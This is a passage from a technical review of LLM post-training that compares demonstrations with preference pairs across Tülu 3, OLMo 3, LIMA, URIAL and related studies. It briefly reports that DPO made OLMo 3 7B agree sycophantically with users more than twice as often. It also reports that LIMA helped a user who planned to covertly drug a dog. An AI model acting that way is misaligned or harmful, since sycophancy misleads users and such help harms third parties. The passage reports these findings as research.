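Stronger evidence comes from a full post-training run. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers from large models to 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected answer from the 1.5B version. They counted the larger model's answer as better without having the answers rated, a rule that agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 80.5% of the time.

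DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data. The Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers averaged only 57.5. It scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, though, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 there may come from ordinary learning from a better teacher. That cannot explain the rise in instruction following from 71.3 to 78.6, because the Qwen model scored only 64.0 on that test. Using an even weaker teacher, the 1.5B model paired with a 0.5B one, still raised Tülu's average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model's own average was 45.8.

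Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger differences in quality generally gave larger gains, but the gains levelled off once the difference passed about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. SFT helped only when the answers came from models stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger they were. SFT on the 72B model's answers still helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. Tülu had already learned from strong demonstrations, some by people and some by GPT-4o, so there was probably less for SFT to add.

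### A proof for a simpler learner

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and it classifies points by which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction they fall on. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the true one, the model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with cosine $\alpha_c$ to those of a worse teacher with cosine $\alpha_r$.

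On average, each training step moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, along the difference between their directions. That difference has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the true direction. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both may be. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm only if they reinforce the student's own. The student therefore improves at first if

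$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction that lies at right angles to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the teachers' difference. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so $\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$ is close to zero and the first term decides.

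Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student, but the improvement may be tiny. If all the errors are exactly unrelated, the formulas imply that the student can reach 80.2% at best. If training then continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers and is right only 57% of the time, worse than either teacher.

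So the theorem explains why the model learns in the right direction, but not why language models gain several points. It also suggests that developers should stop such training early, and the developers of OLMo 3 found this necessary in practice.

### Demonstrations and pairs in OLMo 3

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same comparison in a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The developers had already trained a 7B model on about 2.3 million demonstrations. For preference tuning, they took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, again without a judge. In a second experiment, they added reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

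| Training of the 7B model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| **Second experiment:** SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
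| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores, while DPO on the pairs raised the average by 2.6 points. The developers suspect that the chosen answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. However, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments, SFT on a stronger model's answers helped. Another possibility is that the 7B model got worse because it switched from the reasoning style of its first teachers to that of a new one, but the developers did not test this. A teacher's benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to whether imitating it will help.

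DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, raising the average score by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points after it. Each result comes from one run, and the developers measured a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points between runs on their noisiest benchmarks, although an average over ten benchmarks varies less. Reinforcement learning also lasted only 1,000 steps in this comparison. The 32B version of the model was still improving after 2,300 steps, so a longer run might narrow or widen the gap.

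DPO made the model worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised this ability above its level before DPO. On the AIME problems, the DPO model gave less varied answers than the SFT model but solved more problems when given many attempts at each. If DPO had only made the model more likely to give answers that were already its most likely ones, extra attempts would have helped it less.

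### Shortcuts in cheap pairs

Taking all the chosen answers from one model and all the rejected ones from another makes pairs cheap, but it also gives the training program an easy way to tell them apart. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, will then find the chosen answer 75% of the time without any regard to quality. In general, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show, a feature that appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones identifies the chosen answer with probability

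$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|.$$

More data from the same two models will not shrink this advantage. If many models write the answers and a judge picks the better answer in each pair, each model's habits appear in both the chosen and the rejected answers and tend to cancel out.

Curci and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference pairs on one set of prompts. DPO on the original data, in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them, raised the average score of a 1B OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points. When only two models wrote the answers, the average score fell by a mean of 0.14 points across several such pairs of models. Other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also either gained less from two-model data than from the original data or scored lower after training on it.

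Length was one shortcut, since the answer from Qwen3 4B was longer than the one from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of cases. In pairs from two OLMo 2 models, length did not indicate which answer was chosen, but a simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to mathematics problems ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time. In training, models also learned to separate chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on single-pair data, although their benchmark scores were worse. This is consistent with a learned shortcut, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic cues to test it. When they instead drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four trained models improved on the single-pair results, but all four remained well below the level reached with the judged data.

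These results show that unjudged pairs do not always work as well as judged ones, though they do not refute Geng and colleagues, who used different models. OLMo 3's developers used both kinds for their non-reasoning model and found that each helped. Using unjudged pairs can also affect behaviour that benchmarks do not measure. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7B OLMo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and single-pair data increased this more than judged data did.

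### Dividing a fixed budget

Comparing SFT on the chosen answers with DPO on the pairs isolates the value of the rejected answers. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for comparisons and paying for new demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs, using Llama and Qwen base models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on four tasks: summarising, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. For each budget from 100 to 20,000 examples, they varied the share of demonstrations from 100% to zero. When they used both kinds of data, they ran SFT before DPO.

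With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures contained more preference data, often three comparisons for every demonstration. The mixture could matter more than the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. A second method of preference tuning gave similar results.

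These experiments counted a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues found only a modest difference in cost, although the usual case for preference data assumes that comparisons are much cheaper. They paid about 0.23 cents for GPT-4o to write a demonstration and 0.11 cents for it to judge a pair. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, though these come from different projects. They also recalculated their results with demonstrations costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as comparisons. SFT alone remained the best choice only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

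Preference data did well even at equal prices, so lower cost does not fully explain its advantage in these experiments. Part of the advantage may come from better answers in the pairs. For summarising, the demonstrations were Reddit users' own summaries, which vary in quality, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 study and included summaries written by models. An SFT run on the chosen summaries would have separated the effect of better answers from the effect of training on comparisons. In mathematics, where both kinds of data came from GPT-4o, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

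Applying DPO directly to a base model, without demonstrations, worked badly. The smaller models barely improved on any task. The 8B model eventually learned to summarise and follow instructions from large amounts of data, but made little progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They read 50 of the model's answers to find the cause. The base model often replied to a mathematics problem with just a number or phrase, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it reasoned in steps more often, but did not reliably use the required format or get many more answers right.

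Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO solved most of the problem, improving results on analytical tests such as these school problems by 15 to 20%. This fits the mathematical limit on how far DPO can favour answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. A few demonstrations make step-by-step answers common, and DPO can then choose among them. Weakening the KL penalty also improved the mathematics results slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

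### Lost variety and falling probabilities

Training that favours some answers over others tends to make a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made answers less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, as expected mathematically when β is small.

Newer measurements suggest that demonstrations can reduce a model's variety even more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through the stages of three versions of OLMo 3. At each stage, they sampled 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

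| Version of OLMo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions that used them. The demonstrations for the Think version came from only two models, which may explain why it lost so much variety. The Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT and then learned from demonstrations by a wider range of models. This second round of SFT raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that SFT can move a model's variety up or down towards that of the training data. DPO removed more variety from the Instruct version than from the Think version,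 probably because the Think version had little left.

How much this loss of variety matters depends on the task, because some of the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues attributed 38% of the loss on a set of programming problems to correct answers becoming more alike, compared with 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. In creative writing, 16 stories by the base model contained the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, while 16 by the finished models contained fewer than three. A judge model still preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

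DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, whereas SFT on the chosen answers raised both in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues observed this drop in two of their 21 pairings, in which the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. These were also the only pairings that left Tülu worse than before. Geng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that both answers were so much better than Tülu's own that lowering their probability taught the model to avoid good behaviour. The result means that developers cannot simply use the best available answers for both sides of a pair. ORPO guards against lowering both probabilities by keeping the SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer.

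### When pairs add something

A rejected answer can help only if it contains information that the chosen answer does not already imply. Feng and Yang (2026) tested a case where it contains none in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The only possible answers are yes and no, so the right label implies the wrong one. SFT reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. Each method was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance. The result also suggests that DPO does not always need SFT first, at least when the model only has to pick one of two labels.

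Feng and Yang also had the model continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as chosen answers and the model's own attempts as rejected ones. DPO on fewer than 100 pairs improved the match with Shakespeare's text by at most about 0.3 points, roughly as much as scores varied between random seeds. Making 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts, with five rejected attempts each, gave no gain, which suggests that adding rejected answers to a few prompts is a poor substitute for adding prompts.

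When there are many possible answers, it matters where the good ones lie. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares families of training methods on toy problems, artificial language tasks and two standard sets of preference data. The methods differ in whether they train on fresh answers from the model and whether they have a negative gradient, meaning that they actively lower the probability of some answers. DPO has a negative gradient but uses a fixed data set. Reinforcement learning has both features, because it trains on fresh answers and lowers the probability of any that score below average. SFT on the chosen answers has neither.

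All the methods learned from the same preferences, but those with at least one of the two features generally did better than SFT on the chosen answers, and the benefits of the two features added up. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how each method handles several good answers. Suppose ten good answers to a prompt each have a probability of 1%. SFT on all ten raises each one slowly because it raises them all together. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on whichever good answers it finds first. This makes it useful sooner, since a user needs only one good answer, but also makes it lose variety sooner.

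The advantage depends on the starting model. If the good answers are already likely, SFT on a fixed data set can be enough. Fresh answers matter most when the good ones are unlikely at first, because training can then move towards them in steps. A negative gradient matters most when the preference data differ from what the model would write itself. But if the model almost never produces an answer of the right kind (the cold-start problem), demonstrations are the quickest way to introduce it.

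The choice between SFT and preference training therefore depends on whether better demonstrations are still available. While people or stronger models can supply answers that clearly improve on the model's own, SFT is simple and effective, and below about 1,000 examples it is the better use of the money. When imitating the available answers stops helping, as the OLMo 3 developers found, preference pairs can still improve the model, provided that the two answers differ in quality and not just in length or formatting. The experiments on Llama and OLMo 3 support the claim that demonstrations alone can produce a worse model than preference pairs built from the same answers. They leave open whether other demonstrations could have matched DPO, because the researchers did not try SFT on the preference-tuned models' own answers.

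## How far prompts and demonstrations go without preference data

Several research groups have tried to build assistants without training them on comparisons, and some of these assistants came close to the preference-tuned models of their day. These results are the strongest evidence that post-training doesn't have to include comparisons.

### A thousand chosen demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations with the ordinary SFT loss. They wrote 200 of the demonstrations themselves and took 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks.

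The researchers chose these examples carefully. On Stack Exchange, they selected the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand from the most upvoted posts. They wrote their own answers in a uniform, helpful tone, and 13 of these fully or partly refused a harmful request.

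Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, they preferred LIMA's answer or judged the two equal. They tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model and learned from 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

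Zhou and colleagues saw this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, what remains for post-training is to teach the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", so a small set of examples should be enough. Two further experiments also supported the hypothesis. In one, training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange demonstrations did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, whereas more varied prompts and better example answers did. In the other, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%, though so few examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch.

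The comparison with commercial assistants is less informative about preference data than it looks, because none of the preference-tuned models started from LLaMA 65B, and differences in pretraining may have helped or hurt LIMA. The researchers did not apply preference tuning to LIMA itself, which would have measured what preference data adds.

LIMA was also much less reliable when a request was harmful. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into a barking dog's food and wanted it to look natural, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

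The demonstrations themselves relied heavily on comparisons. At least 550 of the 1,000 came from forums where readers had voted some posts above others, and filtering by votes is a preference judgement. The researchers also chose the final version of LIMA by hand, using 50 development prompts, because the usual measure was unreliable. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange text while its answers got better. LIMA therefore shows that a model can become a fairly good assistant without training on comparisons, but its developers still had to judge which answers were good.

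### Prompting an untouched base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that uses no training beyond pretraining. It puts a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before every user's question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. The answers engage with the question, usually work through numbered points and end with a short summary. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer consoles the user and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

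GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 prompts on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Developer's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

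Lin and colleagues had the tuned version of Llama 2 7B write answers, then checked how the base model would have ranked each chosen token, given the same preceding text. The base model also ranked the token first 77.7% of the time, and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens on which the two models differed sharply concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" or "cannot".

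These percentages understate the effect of tuning. At each position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had started, and a good opening makes a good continuation more likely. A single token can also matter more than all the others. For example, "cannot" may turn an answer into a refusal.

A base model can learn to follow instructions even from answers alone. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers without the questions. In comparisons against a model trained on both questions and answers, a judge model chose the answer-only model's responses 43.3% of the time and the base model's 2.4% of the time. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also reports that models trained only on answers can follow instructions.

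The explanation appears to be that base models already associate questions with suitable answers. In 80.4% of cases, the base model gave a question's real answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did. But it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer. Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% without any training by using three hand-written rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the response, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Fine-tuning only on poems did about as well, but fine-tuning on chess games did not help.

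However, an answer to an unrelated question is easy to reject. These experiments show how little it takes to make a base model answer the question, but choosing the better of two relevant answers is harder, and developers collect preferences for that task.

In later tests, URIAL also fell further behind tuned models as base models improved. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, which scores replies to a question and a follow-up out of 10 each. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama 3 70B showed a similar gap. Part of the problem was that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned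 version. Adding more single-question examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of URIAL's success to its settings for choosing tokens, which always pick the most likely one and penalise repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with them. Tuned models did well under almost any settings, which is a practical advantage of training.

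When the researchers used the same examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, the two methods gave about equally good first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. Both methods used only demonstrations, so this comparison does not measure the effect of preference data. The larger gap between URIAL and finished assistants does not isolate that effect either, because developers had also trained those assistants on many more demonstrations.

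URIAL's prompt also depends on human preferences. Lin and colleagues modelled its example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted its description of the assistant from Llama-2-chat. They presume that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from a reward model trained on human feedback. If so, the prompt's three examples convey a preference that OpenAI needed many comparisons to discover.

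### What a few examples leave out

Raghavendra, who led the study of fixed budgets, had earlier tested whether a few examples really are enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of demonstrations for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

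$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, for example, a developer would need 16 times as many examples to double the score. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but the scores had not levelled off after a few hundred examples as the hypothesis suggests.

An analysis of the errors explains why both sides found support. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands of examples.

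Human-style ratings can hide this difference. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics model solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA model solved 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's grading instructions, it preferred the LIMA model in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model in 0.24%. A judge that rewards a chatty style will therefore overrate a model with little training, which casts doubt on the evidence for the hypothesis. These verdicts would have made poor preference data, since they favoured the model that was wrong more often.

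Raghavendra and colleagues improved their models with more demonstrations rather than comparisons. Their results weaken the claim that 1,000 examples are enough for everything but do not show that demonstrations are the wrong kind of data.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its last layer alone, because such changes can alter the choice of words but not how the model processes the text. They froze the rest of Llama 2 and trained its last layer to match the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat, the version Meta tuned with SFT and RLHF. The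 table shows the results for the 7B model, alongside URIAL and fine-tuning on LIMA's data.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Harmfulness (lower is better) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 3.84 | 34% |
| With URIAL | 4.9% | 0.00 | 1.29 | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 0.86 | 4.63 | 42% |
| With a new last layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
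| Llama-2-chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 68% |

The new last layer was enough to match Llama-2-chat on safety and toxicity. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, it achieved 58% of Llama-2-chat's improvement in mathematics and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. The gap in truthfulness came mainly from the 13B model, which scored 55% with the new layer, compared with 71% for the chat version.

A mathematics problem about the total price of some pastries illustrates what was missing. The correct answer is $694. The base model just added the prices per dozen. With its new last layer, it copied Llama-2-chat's method and worked out the three subtotals correctly, but then added them up to $894. Llama-2-chat got the total right, so the two answers differ in one digit, which would be a tiny difference in a count of changed tokens.

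LIMA's demonstrations made the 7B model more harmful, which suggests that a good general style does not make a model safe. URIAL did far better with one example of a tactful refusal and a description of a harmless assistant. The experiment with the new last layer shows that safe behaviour requires only a small change to the model once someone has worked out what that behaviour should be. It does not show that safety needs no preference data, because the layer learned its behaviour from a preference-tuned model.

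The last layer may also be the wrong place to separate what a model knows from how it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, and compared what they detected with the model's answers. For statements containing a negation, the probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. The probes also did well at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but post-training on average made the models' answers to that question worse.

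Both results fit the idea that post-training mainly changes how a model uses what it already represents. In two models whose developers released a version after each training stage, the change in how the models judged authorship arose during SFT and came from the early layers. Laubrock found that adding 2,000 labelled examples from news texts to the fine-tuning data improved this judgement for newspaper and textbook material but reversed it for chat messages. Demonstrations alone can therefore select among a model's existing abilities, and this can make the model better or worse.

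### Measuring selection in bits

Much of this dispute turns on what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measurement. Suppose a task $T$ comes with a way of scoring answers, and a developer has a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ with that model is the length of the shortest program that does it:

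$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The program's length includes its code and any data inside it, but not the model or standard software libraries. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

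Program length puts the earlier arguments on one scale. A program might contain a prompt such as URIAL's, a compressed set of demonstrations for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of additional weights. No procedure can find the shortest possible program in every case, so a program that works gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. In the experiments, the best very short programs used prompts, the best medium-sized ones used training examples, and the best long ones used additional weights.

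Some programs of around 500 bytes raised scores substantially. Without a program, no base model in the study solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the 32B OLMo 3 model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For the 7B model, a 499-byte program raised the score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching a base model's best score could take a far larger program. The 7B OLMo 3 model needed about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following precise instructions. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter.

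After post-training, these models did better and needed much less help. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training makes it easy to reach. But the models may have needed less help partly because the developers of both had included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training.

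The measure also addresses some criticisms of the hypothesis. Scores that keep rising with more demonstrations don't contradict it, because higher targets can have higher complexity. Changing only the last layer produced long programs with poor scores, so it is a bad way to look for a short description of a task. But the definition sets no limit on what counts as short, which makes the hypothesis a matter of degree and leaves no way to decide whether six gigabytes of changes are "superficial".

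### Whether that information must be comparative

If so few bits can select a behaviour, they need not come from comparisons, at least for mathematics, translation and following precise instructions. The information in these experiments' programs came from example answers, or from weights trained on such answers. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so it would take at least 4,358 comparisons to provide as much information as the 545-byte program.

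But the measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and a short program can still take a long search to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept those with the best scores for their length. They could do this easily because all three tasks can be scored automatically.

Nobody has such a scoring program for tact, or for how much caution a medical question deserves. A developer who wants the best of 1,000 possible prompts for these qualities may have to ask people to compare thousands of answers. OpenAI did something similar when it used a reward model to choose GPT-3's few-shot prompt. Yet choosing one prompt among 1,000 adds only about 10 bits of information. A short prompt can therefore be the result of a great many comparisons, and the number can't be inferred from its length.

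Selecting a behaviour involves finding out which behaviour people want and getting the model to show it. Prompts and demonstrations can get a model to show a chosen behaviour with little data, but they can be used to find out what people want only if someone already knows how to recognise or write a good answer.

### Rewards built from demonstrations

SFT may not use all the information in demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes recent attempts to infer a reward from demonstrations, which would allow reinforcement learning without collecting preference judgments. One motive is privacy, since preference annotators have to see the data.

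The simplest example is SPIN, which *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes as working in rounds. In each round, DPO trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers, and the improved model then writes the rejected answers for the next round. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), four rounds raised the average benchmark score of a 7B model already trained with SFT from 58.1 to 63.2, with more than half of the gain coming in the first round. DPO on 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4 then added 0.9 points. Most of that increase came from TruthfulQA and one other benchmark, while the mathematics score fell slightly.

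SPIN needs no annotators, but it does use preference pairs. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) calls them "pseudo" preference data. SPIN assumes that the demonstration is always the better response in each pair, which becomes less reliable as the model improves. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a later variant called T-SPIN averaged 42.6 with 50,000 demonstrations, slightly better than the 42.0 SFT averaged with 200,000. SFT averaged 40.7 with 50,000.

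Other methods train a separate network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, and use its output as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained this way predicted preferences on a standard test better than SPIN's implicit reward did. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. It reports that training against such a network nearly matched reinforcement learning with checked answers on a number puzzle, and also worked for writing poetry, where no program can check the result.

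The network may learn to spot something irrelevant. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) made this easy to see by giving their classifier only eight facts about each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained the classifier only once, longer answers earned more reward, and the language model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Retraining the classifier regularly on the model's latest answers kept the average near 648.

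With that correction, the method improved on SFT. A judge model preferred a small Qwen model's answers after SFT to the original model's answers 79.0% of the time. Further training with the new reward raised this to 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for DPO on manufactured pairs. The method needs no preference labels for the task, but it still relies on models that already write and judge well. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and another language model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

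Self-Rewarding PPO comes closest to avoiding comparisons between answers. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first apply SFT to a base model, then reward each answer by how much more likely SFT has made it:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

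The model writes new answers and PPO favours those with a high reward. If the SFT model also serves as the reference model, the formula for the optimum in RLHF gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In effect, training continues in the direction that SFT began. If the base model gives the true answer about the brain 50% of the time and SFT raises this to 60%, the optimum at β = 0.2, one of the values used in the experiments, is 92%. The method can also make a rare answer common. If the base model gives the true answer 1% of the time and the SFT model 5%, the optimum is above 99%, whereas sharpening the SFT model would eliminate the true answer. Demonstrators only need to give the good answer more often than it appears on the web. But the method also amplifies their characteristic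 mistakes. If SFT lowers the rate of true answers from 50% to 40%, the optimum is 8%.

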